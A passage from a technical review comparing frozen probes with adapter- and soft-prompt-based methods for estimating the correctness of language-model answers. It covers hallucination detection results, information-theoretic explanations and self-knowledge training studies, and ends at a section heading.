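Kapoor and colleagues tested LLaMA 2 7B, LLaMA 2 13B, Mistral 7B and the chat version of each. For each model, they trained the frozen probe, the adapters and the prompted adapters described in the previous section. They trained all three on the same pool of graded examples and used 2,000 held-out examples to set the temperature for rescaling. The training datasets cover subjects such as science, common sense and reading comprehension, but do not include MMLU.

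On multiple-choice MMLU, the frozen probe beat the untrained baselines, including the model's own probability for the option it chose. On the open-ended version, good performance required both adapters and the correctness prompt. Adapters with the prompt beat the probe on both versions, by a wider margin on the open-ended one.

Kapoor and colleagues present these results in charts, without a table of exact values. The error bars cover two standard deviations across the six models. Some models' answers are easier to judge than others', so the bars reflect that variation as well as any inconsistency in the gap. Taking the difference between two estimators on each model, then averaging over the six, would show more clearly how consistent the gap is.

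Even the adapted estimators averaged an AUROC of only 71.6% with the penalty, which means they ranked a random wrong answer above a random correct one about 28% of the time.

Kapoor and colleagues trained the adapters on different numbers of graded examples, from 200 to 20,000, and tested them on open-ended MMLU. About 1,000 examples were enough to beat the untrained prompt and the sampling method, and worked almost as well as 20,000. More examples kept helping, but each extra one helped less after about 5,000. A person who grades one answer a minute could label 1,000 in about 17 hours, so hand grading is practical even where no automatic grader exists.

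That number may not hold for other methods or tasks. Chen and colleagues' soft prompts, for example, still improved considerably beyond 1,000 training questions.

### Fabricated details in long answers

Obeso and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison, because their frozen and adapted detectors use the same linear head on the same layer and learn from the same labels with the same detection loss. The adapted detector adds only the adapters and a weak penalty on changes to the model's behaviour. For the two Llama models below, they trained the detectors on about 25,000 annotated answers from five models.

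LongFact is a set of prompts that ask for detailed factual answers. HealthBench contains medical questions and MATH contains maths problems, and the training data included neither. Recall is the share of fabricated details that a detector flags when its threshold is set so that it flags 10% of accurate ones. For TriviaQA and MATH, the detector judges one answer per question instead of many details.

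| Test set | Model | AUROC, linear probe | AUROC, adapters | Recall (%), linear probe | Recall (%), adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.854 | 0.894 | 58.8 | 68.0 |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.867 | 0.905 | 64.5 | 72.3 |
| HealthBench | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.856 | 0.896 | 58.4 | 68.0 |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.873 | 0.906 | 64.8 | 71.2 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.918 | 0.965 | 76.5 | 90.6 |
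| | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.948 | 0.983 | 85.9 | 94.9 |
| MATH | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.845 | 0.885 | 57.4 | 69.1 |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.864 | 0.875 | 68.8 | 64.8 |

The adapters improved AUROC in all eight rows, by 0.01 to 0.05. The gain also held for models other than Llama and for small training sets. Obeso and colleagues trained detectors for Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral Small 24B on only 2,000 annotated answers each, and the adapters raised AUROC on LongFact by 0.04 to 0.06.

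The adapters had lower recall only in the last row, where they ranked the 70B model's maths answers slightly better overall but caught fewer wrong ones at the 10% threshold. This is possible because AUROC averages over all thresholds. The reversal may also be chance. The test has 500 problems, so a 4-point difference in recall is at most 20 answers, and probably far fewer, because recall counts only wrong answers.

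The TriviaQA scores probably overstate how well these methods would work in ordinary use. Obeso and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and kept only the questions that the model got right every time or wrong every time. This removes the borderline questions, which are hardest to judge. On this set, the entropy of the 8B model's next-token probabilities reached an AUROC of 0.938 without any training, higher than the linear probe's but not the adapters'.

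Claude Sonnet 4 labeled the long answers used for both training and testing, so an adapted detector could gain an advantage by learning Sonnet's labeling patterns. Obeso and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 relabel 224 of the 8B model's test answers, and AUROC rose from 0.910 to 0.923 for the 8B model's detector and from 0.933 to 0.941 for the 70B model's. The detectors therefore don't seem to depend on Sonnet's particular errors, although this check can't reveal errors that both Claude models make.

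One result from Obeso and colleagues conflicts with Kapoor and colleagues' conclusion that a prompt is key to good performance. Obeso and colleagues asked each Llama model whether a sentence from its own answer contained a hallucination, and read the reply as yes or no. Without training, this gave an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.89 on TriviaQA but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers. Training adapters to give the right reply barely improved on that. Changing the features through training was therefore not enough by itself, and in this case a new linear head worked much better than reading yes or no from the model's own vocabulary.

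The results may conflict because the tasks differ. Kapoor and colleagues' prompt follows a single short answer, while Obeso and colleagues' question follows a long text and refers back to one sentence in it. Obeso and colleagues also chose their wording before training the adapters, and they acknowledge that choosing the wording and adapters together might have worked better.

### What 70% recall means in use

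Suppose the 70B model writes 1,000 factual details, of which 200 are fabricated. At the threshold used in the table, either detector wrongly flags 80 of the 800 accurate details. With LongFact's recall figures, the results would be:

| | Linear probe | Adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated details flagged | 129 | 145 |
| Fabricated details missed | 71 | 55 |
| Share of flags that are right | 62% | 64% |
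| Share of unflagged details that are fabricated | 9.0% | 7.1% |

The adapters catch 16 more fabricated details, a worthwhile improvement for someone who checks every flagged detail. But both detectors miss too many errors for readers to trust the unflagged text.

Obeso and colleagues' abstention test on SimpleQA shows how much this matters when a system acts on the scores. The system abstains whenever a token's score passes 0.5. For Llama 3.3 70B, abstaining cut wrong answers from 55% to 9% of all questions. It removed about 83% of the wrong answers, but also 55% of the correct ones.

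In the other four models, abstention removed 80% to 87% of wrong answers, but also 46% to 71% of correct ones. The 70B detector separates right from wrong much less well on SimpleQA's hard questions than on LongFact, where it caught 72% of fabricated details and wrongly flagged 10% of accurate ones. Obeso and colleagues consider the method impractical for deployment at this level of reliability. They ran the test only with adapters, so it doesn't show how much worse a frozen probe would have done.

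### Newer models and shorter answers

*HARISSA* (Alkiek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares frozen and adapted features in Qwen 3.5 4B. It trains adapters together with linear heads that predict correctness, discards the heads, and then fits one logistic regression to the adapted model's activations and another to the original model's. Both regressions use the same settings, including the penalty, so the difference in their performance comes almost entirely from the features.

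The multiple-choice test questions come from MedQA and MedMCQA, two collections of medical exam questions, and BBH, a set of reasoning tasks. The model answered each question once directly and once after a long chain of reasoning.

| Test set | Mode | Frozen | Adapted | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Direct | 0.716 | 0.840 | 0.124 |
| | After reasoning | 0.812 | 0.818 | 0.006 |
| MedMCQA | Direct | 0.680 | 0.759 | 0.079 |
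| | After reasoning | 0.716 | 0.746 | 0.030 |
| BBH | Direct | 0.752 | 0.914 | 0.162 |
| | After reasoning | 0.852 | 0.928 | 0.076 |

*AUROC of Alkiek and colleagues' probes at the last token of the answer.*

The adapted features were better in every row, but the gain was much smaller after reasoning. The 0.006 gain on MedQA is too small to distinguish from zero with 1,273 test questions. Many recent models reason by default, so the reasoning rows are probably the better guide to current practice.

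Alkiek and colleagues also fitted probes to the last token of the prompt to predict whether the model would succeed before it answered. Adaptation raised the AUROC of these probes by only 0.01 to 0.05, so most of its benefit comes when judging a finished answer.

Each figure comes from one training run. The paper's text reports an average gain of 0.12 on MedQA across the two modes, but the separate results above average 0.065. The probes also scored slightly different answers, because the adapted model generated its own. Its accuracy differed from the original model's by at most 1.7 points.

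A gap in AUROC matters only if it changes what a system does. Alkiek and colleagues built a system that answers directly and starts slow reasoning only when the probe's confidence in the direct answer is too low. On MedQA, the system was 85.7% accurate with adapted features and 83.2% accurate with frozen ones, taking 33.0 and 36.5 seconds per question, respectively. On BBH, it was 88.7% accurate with adapted features and 86.1% with frozen ones, and the adapted version was again slightly faster. The large gain in AUROC on direct answers therefore raised the system's accuracy by about 2.5 points on each benchmark.

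*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* compares a linear probe to a soft prompt trained jointly with a linear head. Both methods use the same training, validation and test questions, and validation data determines which layer each one reads.

| Model | TriviaQA | GSM8K | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.766 → 0.793 | 0.821 → 0.879 | 0.514 → 0.519 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.762 → 0.856 | 0.776 → 0.839 | 0.700 → 0.734 |
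| Qwen3 32B | 0.755 → 0.868 | 0.704 → 0.783 | 0.737 → 0.838 |

*AUROC of the linear probe, then of the soft prompt with a linear head.*

The soft prompt did better than the linear probe in all nine combinations, and reliably in eight. The exception is the smallest model on MedQA, where neither method was much better than guessing. In eight of the nine combinations, the soft prompt ranked questions better before the model had answered than the linear probe did afterwards.

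It also takes far longer to train. With five trainable vectors, training took about 85 minutes on one GPU for the 8B model on TriviaQA, and about 27 hours for the 32B model on GSM8K.

### Questions unlike the training data

An estimator is most useful if it still works on kinds of question that nobody has graded. Kapoor and colleagues tested four shifts to such questions, but they compared against the frozen probe only when the question format changed.

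To test transfer between question formats, the researchers trained estimators on multiple-choice questions and applied them to open-ended ones, then did the reverse. Transfer from multiple-choice to open-ended questions was harder. In that direction, the frozen probe did badly, while the prompted adapters did almost as well as adapters trained on open-ended questions. The prompted adapters also beat a probe trained on open-ended questions. This is the paper's strongest evidence for adapting the features, because that probe had more relevant training data.

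The prompted adapters also worked on new subjects. The training data contained almost no social science, yet they performed about as well there as in the other groups of MMLU subjects. The SelfAware dataset mixes answerable questions with ones that have no known answer. The adapters' estimates were well calibrated on the answerable questions, and their confidence on the others was lower than the untrained prompt's. A frozen probe might have done just as well in both cases.

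The fourth test used 62 easy programming problems, although the training data contained no code. It compares the prompted adapters with the untrained prompt.

| Model | Correct solutions | ECE (%), untrained prompt | ECE (%), adapters | AUROC, untrained prompt | AUROC, adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 2 of 62 | 41.0 | 46.4 | 0.569 | 0.800 |
| Mistral 7B | 17 of 62 | 70.2 | 21.4 | 0.662 | 0.851 |
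| Mistral 7B Instruct | 13 of 62 | 52.7 | 56.1 | 0.471 | 0.702 |

LLaMA 2 7B's AUROC provides very little evidence that the ranking improved, because it depends on where just two correct solutions rank among 60 wrong ones. If one correct solution ranked first and the other ranked above 36 of the wrong ones, the AUROC would be 0.80. Moving the first one to last place would lower it to 0.30. The two Mistral models provide better evidence, though their samples are also small.

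Calibration improved greatly for Mistral 7B but became slightly worse for the other two models, so it did not transfer reliably. LLaMA 2 7B solved 3% of the problems and had an ECE of 46%, so its average estimated confidence was about 50% if the estimates were too high throughout. Such an estimator will probably need recalibrating for a new kind of task.

In Obeso and colleagues' tests, the adapters kept most of their advantage on unfamiliar medical questions. For the 70B model, the gain was 0.033 on HealthBench, compared with 0.038 on LongFact. The 70B model's gain on MATH was only 0.011, but the 8B model gained as much on MATH as on LongFact.

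The training data can matter more than the choice between frozen and adapted features. Obeso and colleagues trained linear probes on short trivia answers and tested them on long texts. These probes scored about 0.10 AUROC lower than probes trained on long texts, however many short answers they were trained on. When tested on short answers, probes trained on long texts scored less than 0.05 below those trained on short answers. The researchers did not repeat this test with adapters, but the 0.10 gap is more than twice what adapters added on long texts.

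Frozen features clearly had the higher AUROC in only one test, and both methods nearly failed there. In that test, *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* trained detectors for Gemma 3 12B on two datasets and tested them on answers from a third.

| Unseen dataset | Linear probe | Soft prompt |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.549 | 0.625 |
| MedQA | 0.512 | 0.527 |
| GSM8K | 0.568 | 0.516 |

*AUROC.*

The soft prompt did better on trivia and the linear probe did better on maths, but none of these scores would be good enough to use. Adapting the features helped with a change of format in Kapoor and colleagues' tests, but here it did not make up for training on different kinds of answers and errors from those in the test data. They trained on 16 datasets, compared with two here, which may explain part of the difference.

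### Whether the frozen probes were good enough

A comparison can exaggerate the gap if the frozen probe uses a poorly chosen layer or overfits. A careful test would look more like that of Bhandari and colleagues, who chose each probe's layer on validation data, searched for good training settings, and tried linear and non-linear probes on identical data. They did not test adapters, however, and the four studies that do compare frozen and adapted features fall short of this procedure in different ways.

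| Study | Layer the frozen probe reads | Frozen classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and colleagues | Last | Small neural network |
| Obeso and colleagues | 95% of the way through | Linear |
| Alkiek and colleagues | One layer, chosen on MedQA | Linear, moderate fixed penalty |
| *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* | Best on validation data | Linear, default penalty |

The choice of layer is the clearest weakness. Kapoor et al. and Obeso et al. read layers at or near the end of the network, while later work, such as *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, usually finds the best signal nearer the middle. In Lee et al.'s tests, moving from the last layer to the best one raised average AUROC by 0.034, almost as much as the adapters added in most of Obeso et al.'s comparisons.

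Another result suggests that Kapoor and colleagues' probe was weak. On open-ended MMLU, it did about as well as a classifier trained on general-purpose sentence embeddings from a separate model. A good probe should do better than that classifier because it has access to the activations of the model that wrote the answer.

Alkiek and colleagues read layer 32 in both the 4B and 9B versions of Qwen 3.5. In *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, Liu, Tang and Tung (2026) found that layer 17 of the frozen 9B model worked best on validation data. The two studies use different questions, so this doesn't prove that layer 32 was a bad choice. But if Alkiek and colleagues chose layer 32 using adapted models, it may suit adapted features better than frozen ones.

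The soft-prompt comparison avoids the problem with layers, but the penalty on its linear probe may be too weak. The probe's AUROC for judging maths answers fell from 0.821 to 0.704 as the model grew. The largest model has 5,120 features per activation, and the probe learned from only 6,473 maths examples, so overfitting is likely. The decline could also occur because larger models make fewer mistakes on these problems, which leaves the probe fewer wrong answers to learn from.

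Xi and colleagues' linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.948 on TriviaQA, which suggests that frozen probes can do much better than those in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*. With the same family of models, the same dataset and a similar number of questions, PEP's linear probes scored about 0.76 and its best soft prompt scored 0.868. Besides using a different probe, Xi and colleagues had the model reason before answering and used a language model to grade its answers, whereas PEP used substring matching. Together, the differences between the studies had a larger effect on AUROC than adapting the features did.

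Reading frozen activations in a better way can also improve confidence estimates about as much as adapters do. Liu and colleagues reimplemented Azaria and Mitchell's classifier for Qwen 3.5 9B and compared it with a network that reads the activation of every token in the question and the answer. They trained both on questions that require combining several facts, then tested them on similar questions and on three unfamiliar datasets. A third version also used token probabilities, attention patterns and measurements of what each layer adds to the activation.

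| Test set | Azaria and Mitchell's classifier | All tokens, activations only | All tokens, several signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar questions | 0.795 | 0.834 | 0.839 |
| PopQA | 0.889 | 0.917 | 0.924 |
| Natural Questions | 0.785 | 0.795 | 0.814 |
| TriviaQA | 0.843 | 0.859 | 0.874 |

*AUROC in Liu and colleagues' tests without retrieved documents, averaged over three training runs.*

The full system improved on the older classifier by 0.03 to 0.04 on every set without changing the model. Kapoor and colleagues modelled their frozen probe on the same classifier, so the probe might have improved by a similar amount. Adapters might also benefit from reading every token, but Liu and colleagues did not test them.

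Adapters also have roughly a thousand times as many trainable parameters as a linear probe. This is fair if the question is which method gives the best estimates from the same graded examples. The difference matters more for the claim that changing the features causes the gain, since a larger classifier might achieve the same gain on frozen features. The right control would be a classifier with several million parameters that reads the frozen features of every token, and none of the four studies includes one.

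Kapoor and colleagues used a single learning rate, so their adapters may not have been at their best either. A better layer and a stronger penalty could plausibly close much of a gap of 0.04, the typical size in Obeso and colleagues' tests. These changes are less likely to close the gaps of 0.12 and 0.16 that Alkiek and colleagues found for direct answers, unless layer 32 was an unusually poor choice for the frozen model.

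## Why training through the model can help

A probe can use only information that is easy to read from the frozen activations at its position. Adapters change the computation that produces those activations, so the same simple head may be able to extract more information. The practical effect of the extra training is harder to establish. It might teach the model to check the answer, estimate how hard the question is, or expose an uncertainty signal that was already there.

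### Usable information

Adapters can't give an activation any new information about the text. The activation is the result of a computation on the question and answer. According to the data processing inequality, no computation t on an input X can increase the information that X carries about another variable Y:

$$I(t(X);Y) \le I(X;Y)$$

The mutual information I measures how much an observer with unlimited computing power would learn about Y from X.

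In principle, frozen activations don't lose any of the text either. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different texts almost surely give a standard language model different activations at the last token. The proof covers models that start from random weights and train by gradient descent for any fixed number of steps. Billions of comparisons in six models found no two texts with the same activation. The proof doesn't cover quantization, which rounds numbers to save memory, and Kapoor and colleagues used 8-bit quantization when they trained their adapters. Rounding makes it possible for two texts to have identical activations, but this is probably still very rare.

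Frozen and adapted activations are equally good by this measure. Both identify the exact question and answer, and if the question has a settled answer, that is enough to determine whether the given answer is correct. An observer who could recover the question and answer from the frozen activation and look up the facts would not need adapters.

A small probe can't do that, since even recovering the text is laborious. The algorithm that Nikolaou and colleagues propose needs the activations at every position and tries candidate tokens one at a time. They leave efficient recovery from only the last activation to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also distinguishes the fact that only one text fits the activations from the difficulty of finding that text efficiently.

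Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that takes the observer's limits into account. It starts from a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes, and compares the lowest expected log loss they can reach with and without X:

$$I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y) - H_V(Y \mid X)$$

H_V(Y) is the loss of the best constant forecast, and H_V(Y | X) is the loss of the best predictor in V that sees X. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are correct. The best constant forecast is 0.6, with an average log loss of 0.673. If the best linear probe on an activation has a loss of 0.5, the activation contains 0.173 nats of information about correctness that linear probes can use.

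Unlike mutual information, usable information can grow through computation. In an example from Xu and colleagues, an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power could learn as much from an encrypted message as from the original, but a real reader learns almost nothing until someone decrypts it. *Data Checklist* (2024), which uses the same measure to test datasets, explains that computing a feature makes existing information more usable without creating new information. Adapters can likewise make existing evidence about correctness more usable.

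A more powerful probe can also use more of the information. Widening the family V can only lower the best achievable loss, but researchers can't be sure of finding the best predictor with N training examples. In Xu and colleagues' bound, the estimation error grows with the complexity of the family and typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many graded examples. Adapters also have this problem, since they have millions of trainable numbers. Their advantage is that training starts from a model that can already process the question and the answer.

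### A toy case

Suppose a model has two independent features, x₁ and x₂, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The first represents the model's information about the correct answer to a question, with +1 for Canberra and −1 for Sydney. The second represents the answer given, coded the same way. The answer is correct when the two features match.

As with Bhandari and colleagues' four-class labels, correctness here depends on the product of two signals. A linear probe computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. The two kinds of correct answer score b + (w₁ + w₂) and b − (w₁ + w₂), and the two kinds of wrong answer score b + (w₁ − w₂) and b − (w₁ − w₂). Each pair is symmetric around b, so whenever one kind of correct answer scores above one kind of wrong answer, the opposite correct kind scores below the opposite wrong kind. These comparisons cancel, and the AUROC is exactly 0.5 for any choice of weights.

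The log loss is lowest when both weights are zero, so the information usable by linear probes is zero, even though x₁ and x₂ together determine the label completely. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes highly non-linear encodings that have high total information but little that a simple predictor can use, and this example is an extreme case.

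Now suppose the next layer has two idle ReLU units. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. These two ignore x₁ and x₂ because their weights for both are zero. An adapter adds the weights (1, 1) to the first unit and (−1, −1) to the second:

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

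The update is one column multiplied by one row, so its rank is 1, the smallest possible for an adapter.

| x₁ | x₂ | Answer | First unit | Second unit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Correct | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| −1 | −1 | Correct | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A linear head can now separate correct answers from wrong ones perfectly. If its log-odds are 5 × (sum − 1), it assigns a probability of 0.993 to correct answers and 0.007 to wrong ones.

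The example shows that a rank-one update is enough, but training may not find it. Software usually sets the slope of a ReLU at zero to zero, so a unit whose input is exactly zero passes no gradient back to the adapter. The units would need a small positive bias, or some other input, before training could change them.

A non-linear probe can solve the toy problem without any adapter, because its hidden units can learn the same weights. Adapting the features is therefore unnecessary if both features are present at the position the probe reads.

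The non-linear probe fails if x₁ never reaches the token it reads. Suppose the model represents x₁ at the last token of the question and x₂ at the last token of the answer, and no attention head copies x₁ from the first position to the second. A probe at the end of the answer then receives only x₂, which by itself is unrelated to correctness. An adapter on the attention matrices can get x₁ copied to that position, where later layers can compare it with x₂. A probe that reads every token could also make the comparison, which may partly explain why Liu and colleagues' all-token network did better than a single-token classifier.

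Nikolaou and colleagues prove that every part of the text almost surely leaves some trace in the last activation, so x₁ is not completely absent. But its trace may be too small for the probe to use. If x₁ arrives at a thousandth of its original size, the probe needs a weight a thousand times larger to compensate, which makes the L2 penalty on that weight a million times larger. Variation from the rest of the text can also obscure such a small signal.

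Real models plausibly have this problem. The activation at the end of an answer mainly serves to predict the next token, which may be just a full stop. Comparing the answer with information stored in the model's weights would help little with that prediction. A correctness prompt makes the comparison useful, and training adapters can teach the model to make it.

### Checking the answer or judging the question

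An estimator can do well without looking at the answer. Suppose a model answers 80% of geography questions and 20% of maths questions correctly, and a test has equal numbers of each. An estimator that outputs 0.8 for geography and 0.2 for maths is perfectly calibrated. Its AUROC is 0.80, because most correct answers are in geography and most wrong ones are in maths. With rates of 70% and 30%, the AUROC would be 0.70, close to the average that Kapoor and colleagues reached with adapters.

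They therefore tested whether their prompted adapters had learned anything more. They kept the questions and correctness labels in the training data but replaced the model's answers with incorrect answer options. For example, if the model had answered "Canberra", the new data might pair "Sydney" with the label "correct". The answer then provides no information about the label, so the estimator can learn only which questions the model tends to get right.

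Across three chat models, the estimator trained on swapped answers did about as well as the frozen probe, but much worse than the estimator trained on real answers. An estimator can therefore roughly match the frozen probe using question difficulty alone. The adapters' further improvement depends on the relationship between question and answer, which fits the toy case.

Part of the drop may have occurred because the estimator trained on swapped answers had only wrong answers in its training data, so real answers, many of them correct, differed from what it was trained on. Equal scores also don't prove that the probe used only difficulty, because two estimators can make different mistakes and still have the same AUROC. Training a probe on the swapped answers would help settle this. If its AUROC matched the original probe's, the original probe probably ignored the answers.

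Other results support this. Alkiek and colleagues found that adapting the features gave a small gain when they were measured before the answer and, for direct answers, a much larger gain when they were measured after it. The question's difficulty can be estimated at both points, but the model can check an answer only after giving it. Xi and colleagues' frozen probe, which reads the activation just before the answer, was also much weaker at telling right from wrong answers to the same question.

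An estimate based on difficulty still helps a user identify the subjects on which the model is unreliable, but it misses isolated mistakes in subjects the model usually gets right.

### Generic features of the text

A sentence embedding is a vector that summarises the meaning of a text. Kapoor and colleagues trained classifiers on embeddings from the open model sBERT and from OpenAI. On open-ended MMLU, both classifiers were competitive with the frozen probe for LLaMA 2 7B and Mistral 7B, but training through the model was much better than all three.

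The embeddings can capture a question's topic and style, but they contain no information about how LLaMA or Mistral processed it. From them, the classifier can learn how often the model fails on similar questions. The match is therefore what one would expect if the probe also relied mainly on the kind of question.

Frozen activations can hold more information than the embeddings do. In a test where true and false sentences covered the same topics, Azaria and Mitchell's classifier did far better on activations from OPT and LLaMA 2 than on those from BERT. On MMLU, a probe on an earlier layer might well have beaten the embeddings.

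The swap test shows that the adapted model used the answer, and the embedding test suggests that this particular probe made little use of it. Neither test shows that the frozen model had no usable evidence about the answer at another layer or position, which weakens the case that adaptation was necessary. Kapoor and colleagues also take the embedding result as a sign that confidence isn't specific to the model that answers, and they test this idea separately by having one model judge another's answers.

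### Routing an existing signal to the output

Another explanation is that the model already represents its uncertainty, and training connects that representation to its output. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* tests this in Llama 3.1 8B. If the explanation is right, the model's self-evaluations should track its uncertainty even before special training, and training on one way of expressing uncertainty should improve another. Training should also make the uncertainty easier for a linear probe to read where the model states its confidence, and changing the relevant activations should change the stated confidence.

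The experiments use two tasks. In the first, the model states its confidence, and the researchers compare this confidence with how evenly the model spreads its probability over the answer options in a separate run. In the second, called the Delegate Game, the model decides whether to answer a question or defer.

All four predictions held. In the pretrained model, stated confidence was related to the separate measure of uncertainty, and the relationship grew stronger after instruction tuning and again after training with low-rank adapters. Training on the Delegate Game improved stated confidence, even though its only labels were "answer" and "delegate", with no numbers. Linear probes recovered more of the uncertainty at the point where the model reported its confidence. Intervening on the activations changed the reported confidence but left answer accuracy largely intact.

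The transfer between tasks is good evidence for a shared signal. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) explains why, using a similar pair of tasks: rating confidence in the answer to one question, and choosing which of two questions the model is more likely to get right. If both tasks rely on the same internal confidence, learning to express it in one should help in the other. Learning only which numbers to write would not help in the other task.

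Both tasks could still share a simpler signal, such as how difficult the question looks. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) describes a version of the Delegate Game designed to discourage models from relying on such surface cues. Even when those cues were statistically controlled for, a model's decisions in the game were in most cases more closely related to its uncertainty over its answers than its self-reported confidence was. Some of the signal therefore seems to come from the model's own processing of the question.

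The increase in what linear probes can recover closely resembles the toy case, where x₁ moves to the position where it is needed. But a frozen probe can be placed where the signal already is, and for multiple-choice questions, anyone with access to the option probabilities can calculate this uncertainty directly. The target is also uncertainty rather than correctness, so a model that puts nearly all its probability on a wrong option would be overconfident if it faithfully reported its very low uncertainty.

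### Training a model to say whether it knows

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, trained models to predict their actual success. Each model answers a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, is asked whether it knows the answer. That conversation doesn't include its trivia answer, so the model's judgement is a forecast.

The training used an evolution strategy, which needs no gradients. At each step, it adds random noise to all the model's weights to create many variants, scores each one, and moves the weights towards the highest-scoring variants. A variant earns one point for a correct answer and one for accurately judging whether it knows the answer. Without the point for correct answers, a model could get a perfect score by answering every question wrongly and always saying it doesn't know.

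| Model | Says it knows, when right | Says it knows, when wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 58% → 58% | 50% → 23% | 43% → 42% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 23% → 71% | 15% → 31% | 36% → 51% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48% → 81% | 24% → 47% | 50% → 61% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 20% → 69% | 19% → 33% | 47% → 56% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17% → 73% | 12% → 39% | 54% → 56% |

*Before and after training, on TriviaQA. The first two columns are calculated from the rates that Park and colleagues report.*

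Before training, Gemma's replies barely predicted whether it would answer correctly. After training, all five models distinguished fairly well between questions they could answer and those they couldn't, though four of them also claimed to know the answer more often than before on questions they got wrong. In the three Qwen models, the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" had an AUROC only somewhat above 0.5 before training (0.601 for the 3B model) and about 0.75 afterwards.

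The improvement carried over to a format not used in training, in which a single prompt allows the model to reply "I don't know". For Qwen2.5 3B, the share of questions on which it either answered correctly or gave that reply rose from 60% to 78%. This again suggests a shared signal rather than a learned response to one prompt.

Park and colleagues used questions about fictional events to rule out recognition of familiar names from pretraining. They first taught Qwen2.5 1.5B half of these questions, then ran the self-knowledge training on real trivia only. On the fictional questions, d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.65. This measures how well the replies separate right from wrong answers, where 0 is chance and Park and colleagues regard 1.0 as moderate.

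The model may still be able to do well on this control by recognising questions from its recent training. It answered 52% of the fictional questions correctly, which suggests that its correct answers came mostly from the half it was trained on. Recognising those questions would still be a kind of self-knowledge, but it wouldn't require the model to check whether it can retrieve the answer.

Park and colleagues also found that the largest 10% of the weight changes produced about three quarters of the improvement in d′ for Qwen2.5 1.5B, and the smallest half produced almost none. This makes it plausible that a limited change is enough, but it isn't evidence for low-rank adapters. Ten percent of 1.5 billion weights is about 150 million, far more than a typical adapter contains, and an update that changes few weights can still have full rank. The method also builds its updates from random noise,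 so many of the smaller changes may just be noise.

These results don't show that trained models beat probes. On TriviaQA, the linear probes in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* did about as well as trained models while using frozen ones, and Xi and colleagues' probe did much better, though the models and procedures differ. Training improves a model's own reports, which start out poor, and the best explanation seems to be that it routes a signal already in the model to those reports. A probe can read the same signal from a frozen model.

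### Adapters trained for another purpose

Changing the features doesn't help by itself. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained adapters to answer questions, but not to predict whether an answer was correct. The researchers trained three models on 2,500 questions from each of three datasets, with short reference answers as the target. They then fitted linear probes to the original and adapted models and used validation data to pick the best layer for each.

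| Model | NQ-Open | TriviaQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.753 → 0.722 | 0.809 → 0.864 | 0.710 → 0.769 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.775 → 0.728 | 0.867 → 0.868 | 0.781 → 0.745 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.760 → 0.727 | 0.856 → 0.865 | 0.736 → 0.741 |

*AUROC of linear probes before and after training with LoRA. NQ-Open contains questions that people typed into a search engine.*

The probes got worse on NQ-Open with every model. On TriviaQA they improved, some slightly and some clearly, and on SQuAD some improved while others got worse. Two LoRA variants gave similarly mixed results. Fewer than 200 of the 2,000 test answers on SQuAD were wrong, so differences of a few hundredths there may be due to chance. The drops on NQ-Open are more consistent, at 0.03 to 0.05 for all three models.

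The comparison also mixes two changes, because training altered both the activations and the answers, and each probe scored its own model's answers. Answer accuracy rose by 0.4 to 3.1 percentage points on NQ-Open and 2.6 to 6.1 on TriviaQA. If training corrected errors that the probe had easily detected, the remaining errors would be harder to detect even with unchanged features. Running the adapted model over the original model's answers would isolate the effect on the features.

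Several methods that use only the model's output improved. For Mistral 7B on TriviaQA, the AUROC of semantic entropy was on average 0.096 higher for the adapted versions than for the original model. Hu, Zhang and colleagues attribute such gains to more uniform answers. When the ten answers sampled for each question vary less in length and form, real disagreement among them is easier to detect.

To check this, they shortened Llama's answers by putting example answers in the prompt, without any training. On NQ-Open, this increased the variation in answer length, and the sampling methods didn't improve. On SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase from a supplied passage, the variation fell by about half and the sampling methods improved. The evidence is a correlation across three datasets in one model, but it suggests why detection from outputs can improve without better features.

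These results are consistent with the gains from adapters trained on correctness. Kapoor and colleagues' method changes the features when the confidence estimate is wrong, whereas ordinary answer training changes them when the model gives the next token in the reference answer too low a probability. Ordinary answer training can weaken a signal of correctness as easily as strengthen it, so a developer who adapts a model to a new subject should refit the probe and check whether it still works as well as before.

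### How fine-tuning can distort features

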